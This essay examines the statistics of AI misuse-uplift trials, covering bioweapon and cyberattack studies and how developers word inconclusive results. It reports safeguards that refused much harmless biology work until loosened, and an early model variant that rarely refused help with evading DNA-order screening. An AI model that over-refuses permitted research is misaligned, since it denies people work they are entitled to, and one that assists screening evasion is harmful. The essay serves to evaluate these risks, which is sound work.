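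One of the 16 researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that a misuse study has to restrict the routes an attacker can take to be feasible, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

### Averages can hide large effects

If a model adds a point to half the participants' scores and takes a point from the other half, its average effect is zero, even though every score has changed. Something like this seems to have happened in Kenya, where Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested a business assistant based on GPT-4 for their paper *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, half of the 640 entrepreneurs got the assistant and the other half got written training guides. The researchers then tracked revenues and profits for about two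 and a half months.

A study of an assistant that advised business owners could not reject the null hypothesis of no average effect. But owners whose businesses had been struggling did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The struggling owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices, which cost them money without fixing the underlying problem.

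Testing many subgroups makes false positives more likely, but past performance is an obvious way to split business owners, so this finding is more believable than most subgroup findings.

Rare effects are a bigger worry for misuse, since the harm might depend on a few people. Suppose a model adds 5 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, to the scores of one person in 50 and does nothing for everyone else. The average uplift is 5/50 = 0.1 points, which lies inside the interval from the 5,000-person study. So that study could not rule out a 5-point gain for 50 of the 2,500 people who used the model. The team would be more likely to notice such an effect if it counted the people who scored at least 5 points above the control group's average. It should expect about 40 of them with the model and 16 without, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

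### A correlation of zero

Researchers also look for relationships within the group that has the model, such as whether people who use it more do better. They usually calculate a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the data follow a straight line. The correlation is zero whenever two quantities are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other, but it can also be zero when they are related.

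| Hours with the model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

In this invented example, the scores follow the formula 6 − (hours − 2)² exactly, so anyone who knows the hours can predict the average score perfectly. The correlation depends on how far each value is from its own average, which is 2 for hours and 4 for scores. Multiplying each pair of distances and adding the results gives:

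(−2)(−2) + (−1)(1) + (0)(2) + (1)(1) + (2)(−2) = 0

Suppose people use a model for zero to four hours, with equal numbers at each hour, and their average score rises steadily from 2 until the second hour, then falls back to 2 at the same rate. Perhaps a little help is useful, but people who rely on the model heavily stop noticing its mistakes. The correlation between hours and scores is exactly zero, even though the two are related. A trial that compared four hours of use with none would also find no difference, because both groups would average 2. Recruiting more people wouldn't reveal the relationship, but plotting the scores against the hours would.

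### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

Suppose a model raises everyone's skill by one standard deviation, a large effect, and people succeed at a task if their skill is above some threshold.

| Skill the task requires | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations above average | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0.13 |
| 2 above average | 2.3% | 16% | 14 |
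| Average | 50% | 84% | 34 |
| 2 below average | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2 |

The gain in skill is the same in every row, but it barely shows on the hardest task (a floor effect) or the easiest one (a ceiling effect). On the hardest task, even a trial with 2,500 people per group would be expected to produce only about three successes with the model and none without it, a difference that would not be statistically significant. Researchers can reduce a floor effect by scoring the intermediate steps.

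### Noisy measurement

Grading errors can also shrink the measured difference. Suppose 50% of people with a model complete a task and 30% of people without it do, but the graders misjudge one attempt in five. They will record a success rate of 50% with the model and 38% without it (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70%). The true uplift of 20 percentage points will appear to be 12, and adding participants will not correct the error.

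Random measurement error weakens correlations too. If the true correlation between use and skill is 0.4, and half the variance in each set of measurements is random error, the expected measured correlation is 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. A team would then need about 210 people instead of about 50 for a 90% chance of detecting the correlation.

### Having access and using it

A trial assigns people access to a model, but it can't make them use it, and it can't always keep the control group away from AI. If using a model adds δ points and merely having access does nothing, then:

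expected difference = δ × (share of the model group who use AI − share of the control group who use AI)

With a true benefit of 1 point, 70% use in the model group and 30% in the control group, the expected difference is only 0.4 points. That is the right answer to the question of what offering the model achieves, but it greatly understates what using it achieves. If the team knows the two shares, it can divide 0.4 by 0.4 and recover the full point. (Strictly, this is the benefit to people who use AI only when someone gives it to them.)

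*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment in Alibaba's customer service department that estimated the effects of both having access to an AI assistant and using it. Access cut the time workers took to identify a customer's problem by about 4% to 11%, depending on how well the workers had performed before. The estimates for use were larger because not everyone with access used the assistant.

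One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects more cheating in uplift studies than in drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Others suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit they used AI. Paying people for good results makes a study more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

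Honest control groups also change over time, because companies keep building AI into ordinary software. Suppose a team runs a study every year with 25 people per group, comparing the newest model with the tools everyone already has, and the true uplift is 0.3 points each time. Each study has only a 13% chance of a significant result. After five years, people could be 1.5 points better than at the start, even though most studies found "no significant uplift". One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem.

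### Written answers and laboratory work

The choice of outcome can make a very large difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. The problems came from eight sets of tests, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

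Ten people, most without a scientific background, answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one coding task, either with or without the models.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to about 12% to 27% accuracy with the models, so the improvement was large even at the lower end.

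On a test of solving practical problems in virology, novices scored 28% with the models and 5% without, while expert virologists scored 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, which makes the comparison between them less impressive. Also, only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets, and another ten might have gained a good deal more or less. Still, the novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets, so the overall result probably isn't due to chance.

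The exception was a long virology design task, on which participants averaged 53% with the models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues call these scores "statistically similar", but with only about 15 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. They suspect that the models had little to add because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. The averages also hide that the group with models did better on one of the task's six parts and worse on three. On one of the coding tasks, nobody in either group scored any points, so that task could not have revealed any uplift.

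These results do not contradict the Active Site trial, in which novices with models from the same period completed the laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them. A novice can have a correct plan and still be unable to carry it out. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who work out a correct plan from 40% to 80%, but only one in ten of those with a correct plan can carry it out. Completion then rises from 4% to 8%. Both the difference of 4 percentage points and the ratio of 2 lie well within the trial's confidence intervals, so models could improve planning a lot and completion modestly without either study being wrong.

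*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the result from Zhang and colleagues as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is plausible. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a similar pattern among professional scientists, who use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. But the two novice studies also differed in their participants, tasks and time allowed. In eight weeks of laboratory work, someone without a model has many chances to learn what a model user might have learned on the first day. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question how far their results apply to physical work.

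### Experts instead of novices

Nobody can recruit real attackers for a study, so researchers use stand-ins, often students, whose motives and skills may be very different. Novices are easy to find and roughly alike, but there is a good argument that help for experts matters more. Experts know which questions to ask and can tell good answers from bad ones, so they can probably exploit an improvement in AI before novices do. If so, anyone who waits for uplift to appear in trials of novices will get the warning too late. Some past attackers were also highly trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

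The best reply is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions of people, there would be about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. By this crude calculation, the two groups would be equally dangerous if an expert were 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed. That ratio isn't absurd for a task that almost no novice can complete, so the calculation doesn't settle which group matters more.

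Results for one group are a poor guide to results for another. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts seemed to gain more than students, though the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse questions. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), an experiment with 318 university students, found that those with stronger prior knowledge tended to benefit more. But *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises a study of 5,172 customer support workers in which the least experienced gained most and the most experienced sometimes did worse work.

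Experts may also gain in ways that a trial doesn't measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI mostly gives experts more speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, rather than entirely new abilities. A trial that recorded only whether they finished a task could miss all of these gains.

### Practice and newer models

People also get better at using AI. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed with the same tool after six months of practice. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that their participants had not used the models as well as they could have. On one set of biology questions, the models scored 61% by themselves, while novices using models scored 42%. Prompting skill may matter less in future, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 handle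 badly written prompts much better than models from mid-2025 do.

A model can change during a study. One interviewee noticed that the same model had begun refusing more requests after an update, so early and late participants would in effect have used different tools.

RAND's study of cyberattacks shows how quickly a result can go out of date. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, a series of hacking challenges, including three complete attacks. Half had access to leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

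Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. But the speed comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so random assignment no longer ensures that it is fair. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, which slowed them down.

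RAND reports "limited evidence of uplift" for complete attacks and estimates that were "generally statistically insignificant", but it does not claim that there was no uplift. If the participants were evenly divided, each condition had about 40 novices, and a 95% interval for the 18-point difference in their completion rates on the easiest attack would extend roughly 20 points either side. AI might have made no difference to novices on that attack, or it might have raised their completion rate by nearly 40 points.

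Some of the same researchers later repeated the challenges with newer AI (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Instead of a chatbot, they used Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer. The people in the trial had eight hours, but Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking.

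This had no control group, so it was not another uplift trial, but so few people had completed the harder challenges that the change is obvious without one. The first study may have been entirely right about chatbots from 2025, but applying its result to the AI available in April 2026 would have been a serious mistake. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

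### Trials can also overstate uplift

Sperisen and colleagues warn that their challenges had no active defenders, who might have detected and responded to an attack. A test of attackers alone also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. Laboratory trials provide equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Their control groups may also have less help than people ordinarily have. The Active Site trial, for example, let participants read online forums but not ask questions on them.

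Participants nearly always know whether they have AI. Those who expect a model to help may try harder, and those without one may give up sooner, so part of the measured uplift could come from their expectations. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the trial is meant to measure, since people outside a trial have expectations about AI too.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* argues that average results, including those from laboratory trials, misrepresent the benefit any particular user gets. Its examples include a METR trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers working on software they knew well.

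Small studies also exaggerate uplift if people pay attention only to significant results. Suppose a model truly adds half a point, and many teams test it with 25 people per group. A team needs a lead of about 0.93 points for a significant result, so every significant estimate will be at least about 1.9 times the true uplift. The average significant estimate will be about 1.26 points, or two and a half times the true uplift.

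## Deciding on safety when no significant uplift was found

A developer has to decide what to do with a model even when a study leaves its uplift uncertain. It might release the model freely, add safeguards such as filters that block dangerous questions, or hold the model back. The right choice depends on both the evidence and how bad each possible mistake would be. Just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, a developer can add safeguards to a model it believes is probably harmless.

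Suppose that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model is ten times as bad as adding them to a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards has an expected loss of 10p, and adding them has an expected loss of 1 − p. Adding safeguards is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees a non-significant result from a study with 90% power should still put p at about 9.5%. Because this is above the threshold, they should add the safeguards even though the model is probably harmless.

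### What a 5% level costs

The significance level sets the trade-off between false alarms and misses. With 25 people per group and a 5% level, the invented team has a 45% chance of missing a 1-point uplift. At a 20% level, that chance would fall to 18%. The team would then need a lead of only 0.48 points for a significant result, so its observed lead of 0.7 points would be significant.

To compare the two levels, the team has to put a cost on each mistake:

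expected loss = P(no uplift) × significance level × cost of a false alarm + P(uplift) × (1 − power) × cost of a miss

With even odds between no uplift and a 1-point uplift, and a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, this gives:

- 5% level: 0.5 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 10 ≈ 2.28
- 20% level: 0.5 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 10 ≈ 0.99

The more lenient level cuts the expected loss by more than half, but it is still far from the best the team could do.

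| Rule, with 25 people per group | False alarms | Misses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards if significant at the 5% level | 5% | 45% | 2.28 |
| Add safeguards if significant at the 20% level | 20% | 18% | 0.99 |
| Always add safeguards | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Add safeguards unless the model group trails by 0.24 points or more | 66% | 1% | 0.40 |

A developer that skipped the study and always added safeguards would do better than one that ran the study and followed either significance test. The study is useful only if the developer uses it to look for strong evidence of harmlessness.

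These weights for the two errors are invented, and other assumptions can favour the 5% level. At even odds, it is the best cut-off if a false alarm is about four times as bad as a miss, as it might be for a company deciding whether to buy a productivity tool. It is also the best cut-off if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm but only about one model in 40 gives a 1-point uplift. So someone who defends the 5% level in a safety test has to believe either that dangerous uplift is rare or that missing it isn't very harmful. OpenAI rejected the second belief in 2024, warning that a miss could be the worse mistake.

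Changing the significance level makes one mistake less likely but the other more likely, while a larger study reduces both. With 69 people per group and a significance level of about 25%, the expected loss falls to 0.18.

### Amazon's trial of four kinds of weapon

Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from July 2026, contains one of the largest uplift studies so far. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports 527 usable red teams (participants who played attackers and wrote plans), though the group sizes add up to 531. The participants had a little relevant education, except in the nuclear domain, which required none. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had access to the model, an unnamed system that Amazon had not yet released.

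In each domain, Amazon divided the participants into three groups. One group wrote a plan using only the internet, and another had the model from the start. The third wrote a plan using only the internet, then revised it with the model in a second session. To measure how much the model helped, Amazon compared plans written with the model against plans written without it, and the revised plans against their first versions.

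Amazon would declare "material uplift" in a domain if at least one measure of plan quality met all these conditions:

- The improvement was statistically significant in both comparisons, after Bonferroni correction.
- The improvement was at least 10% of the measure's scale in both comparisons.

| Domain | Participants | Assisted work rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | No |
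| Biological | 139 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | No |

Requiring two significant results makes uplift harder to detect. If each comparison had a 50% chance of detecting a real improvement and the two were independent, both would detect it only 25% of the time. With 80% power each, both would detect it 64% of the time. Amazon's comparisons were not independent, because both used the first-day plans of the people who later revised them. If those plans happened to be weak, the model would look good in both comparisons, so the joint power was probably a little higher than multiplying suggests. It still can't exceed the power of the less powerful comparison. But a model that helped with many parts of a plan would have several chances to meet the two-result requirement, since meeting it on one measure was enough.

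The total of 527 also makes the study sound more powerful than it was, because the study consisted of four separate trials. In biology, Amazon compared 49 plans written with the model to 90 written without it. An ordinary two-sided test on groups of that size has about 80% power to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. If the Bonferroni correction covered 20 tests, for example, power would fall to about 42%, and the second comparison would lower it further.

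The 10% condition has a different problem. Amazon applied it to the observed improvement. If the true improvement is exactly 10% of the scale, the observed improvement will be below 10% about half the time, however many people take part. A non-inferiority test with the same margin would wrongly clear such a model only 5% of the time.

In the other three domains, "no material uplift" means that no measure met all the conditions, not that the model's help was worth less than 10% of the scale. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans but did not help people starting from scratch as much, so the domain did not qualify. A real attacker would need only one of these kinds of help. Amazon reports the observed differences but no confidence intervals or power figures, so readers can't tell how large an improvement the study ruled out.

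There is still a good case for Amazon's rule. Amazon fixed it before collecting the data, so nobody could choose a convenient threshold afterwards. With many measures in four domains, a looser rule would have produced false alarms that distracted people from the real problem. The rule also guards against mistaking extra time for uplift, because it requires an improvement in new plans as well as revised ones. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the revised plans might have improved simply because people had four more hours to work on them.

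The rule did flag the radiological domain, and Amazon responded by changing the model's training and its content filters. It then retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The new safeguards are a good reason to expect an improvement, but passing the retest is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with only a 25% chance of being flagged would pass a retest three times out of four even if nothing had changed.

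Amazon also compared the experts' estimates of each plan's chance of success with the record of past plots. None of the 89 past biological plots in the database caused 100 casualties, but four caused at least 10. Amazon treated that share as a reasonable upper bound and based its threshold of 4% on it. This was lenient, because a higher threshold is harder to cross. For biological plans written or revised with the model, the technical experts put the chance of causing mass casualties at 2.6% on average, and the experts on attackers' operations put it at 19.6%. Amazon used the lower estimate, which was below the threshold. That choice was also lenient, since the higher estimate was nearly five times the threshold.

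### How developers word uncertain results

OpenAI and Anthropic now often add safeguards because they can't rule out dangerous uplift, without waiting for evidence that it exists. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for "High" capability. It applied the safeguards for that level anyway. It sensibly reasoned that its previous models had been close to the threshold, and that several improvements could together cross it even if each looked minor.

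OpenAI then treated a version of GPT-5 the same way, and both GPT-6.2 models have the High biological and chemical rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to hacking, announcing that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical is the level above High.

The ChatGPT agent card gives 95% confidence intervals for the model's own test scores, but not for how much a person would gain from using it. OpenAI warns that these intervals can be too narrow, especially when a model has had few attempts and succeeds almost always or almost never. To assess how much people would gain, OpenAI relied partly on seven experts, who each used the model for three to five hours and then judged how much it would help others. The phrase "meaningfully help" has no number attached, so it can't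 serve as a margin.

Anthropic's wording is similar. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reported that the company released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out uplift at the level that called for them. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It "conservatively treated" its recent models as if they could.

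Anthropic also has a higher threshold, CB-2, for models that could replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross it. In June, it had reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but called that "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

Part of the evidence for the September decision was that no expert had given a model the top score for uplift. But only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it zero. When none of three experts gives the top score, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would is 63%. The experts' descriptions of the model's failures are better evidence. The experts found calculations wrong by a factor of ten and doses that were guesses, mistakes that a world-leading specialist would be unlikely to make.

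People can also misread the lack of a significant difference as a sign of danger. In another exercise, Anthropic had five teams use AI to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not, and the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But there are ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so even if the specialist teams had taken the top two places, the one-sided p-value would have been 10%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. No team worked without AI, so the exercise also could not show whether AI had helped the generalists catch up. Anthropic's conclusion may be right, but it needs other evidence.

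The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the missing margin in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of Anthropic's next system card. Experts had estimated that reproducing some teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without that number, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close 15 days is to the threshold.

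Independent testers face the same difficulty when they compare a model only with its predecessors. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes" in biological ability and no "distinct step change". The comparison is useful for tracking progress, but it isn't evidence of low uplift, because the earlier models were already rated High.

Google DeepMind's framework also measures uplift relative to a baseline, according to the comparison of safety policies in Amazon's paper. The quoted passages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe different possible attackers, from novices to undergraduates to "medium resourced" actors. None of the passages gives a number for how much uplift would be too much.

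### Standards for reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard meant to make developers' reports good enough for outsiders to judge. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of excellent reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to assess three developers' reports published that spring, before the standard existed. But the criteria are for benchmarks, in which researchers test a model on a fixed set of questions, so a report could meet all 28 and still not let readers interpret a trial with human participants.

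*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, several of which would prevent mistakes in interpreting a non-significant result. It recommends that researchers publish effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals and decide in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. The abstract should state whether the trial aims to show superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, and researchers who expect little or no effect should consider an equivalence test. A team that followed this advice would find it hard to present a failure to find significant uplift as evidence of safety.

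The guidelines recommend requiring p-values below 0.005 before claiming a new effect of AI, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. In a safety test, that threshold could make matters worse. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at that level would miss a 1-point uplift 79% of the time. Under the loss values used earlier, the expected loss would rise from 2.28 to 3.95. Restoring 90% power would take about 119 people per group instead of 69.

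The strict 0.5% level makes much more sense when the claim is that a model is safe. If a team tests whether uplift is below a margin, a false positive means clearing a dangerous model, and the strict level makes that very unlikely. The guidelines also advise researchers to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence rather than sort results into significant and non-significant. A researcher who followed that advice would not be reassured by p = 0.02 in a misuse trial. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

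### Who should have to prove what

People disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when a trial is inconclusive. Some think developers should have to show that uplift lies below a margin before releasing a model. The developer profits from the release, controls access to the model and can afford to test it, while other people bear most of the risk. The FDA's old rule for diabetes drugs is a precedent, since it made companies rule out a large increase in heart risk before approval. This approach also gives developers a reason to run good studies. If they could release a model whenever a test failed to find uplift, a small, careless study would serve them better than a large, careful one.

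The main objection is that this would require impractically large trials and delay useful models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each. Suppose 5% of novices complete a similar task whether or not they use a model, and a developer wants a 90% chance of showing that the model adds less than some margin.

| Margin (percentage points) | People needed in total | Cost at the same rate |
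|---|---|---|
| 5 | 650 | $8 million |
| 2 | 4,100 | $51 million |
| 1 | 16,300 | $200 million |

A large developer could pay for the first of these trials, but it could hardly afford to run the last one for every new model. Several newer models would also probably appear before that trial ended. Delaying a model's release would harm people too, if the model would have helped researchers develop medicines or vaccines sooner.

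This is a strong objection to requiring proof, for every release, that any uplift is below a very small margin, but it doesn't make a small study's non-significant result more informative. A developer that can't afford a study large enough to rule out an uplift of 2 percentage points can still report which larger uplifts its study did rule out.

Pooling several small studies can replace running one large one. Three sound trials with 25 people per group provide about as much information as one with 75. If they used the same model and task, and the model gave no uplift, together they would have a better than 90% chance of ruling out an uplift of 1 point. In practice, teams use different tasks, scoring and definitions of "uplift". The guidelines therefore recommend that every team publish averages, standard deviations and group sizes in a form that others can combine. Teams would also have to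 publish all their trials, because a pool of only the reassuring ones would be misleading.

Pooling trial results across generations of models works better for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. If a trial shows that an older model gave people substantial help, a more capable successor without safeguards probably will too. But the successor's uplift might be above a given margin even if a trial showed that the older model's was below it.

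A second reply is that developers can release a model with precautionary safeguards instead of delaying it until they prove it safe. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work can apply for Mythos. With this option, a false alarm does much less harm than it would if developers had to withhold the model.

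However, such safeguards can also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, Anthropic changed an earlier Fable model to block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false positives. Before then, researchers had presumably been losing help with a great deal of harmless work. After the change, the model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm.

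Safeguards can also fail, so developers have to test them too. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening of DNA orders. Versions with the full safeguards had consistently refused, but the early variant would have offered little protection if someone had got past the filters. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. Precaution protects even less when anyone can download a model's weights, because users can remove its safeguards.

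Critics of precaution also fairly object to the phrase "cannot rule out", because no trial can rule out every uplift, and a developer or regulator that never names a margin could keep restrictions in place whatever the evidence showed. People who want more caution worry that a company will keep finding that its newest model is just below a threshold it never defined. A margin set in advance, preferably by someone other than the developer, would answer both complaints. Until a study rules out an uplift as large as that margin, a developer can still justify releasing a model by showing that its safeguards work, but not by claiming that the uplift is small.
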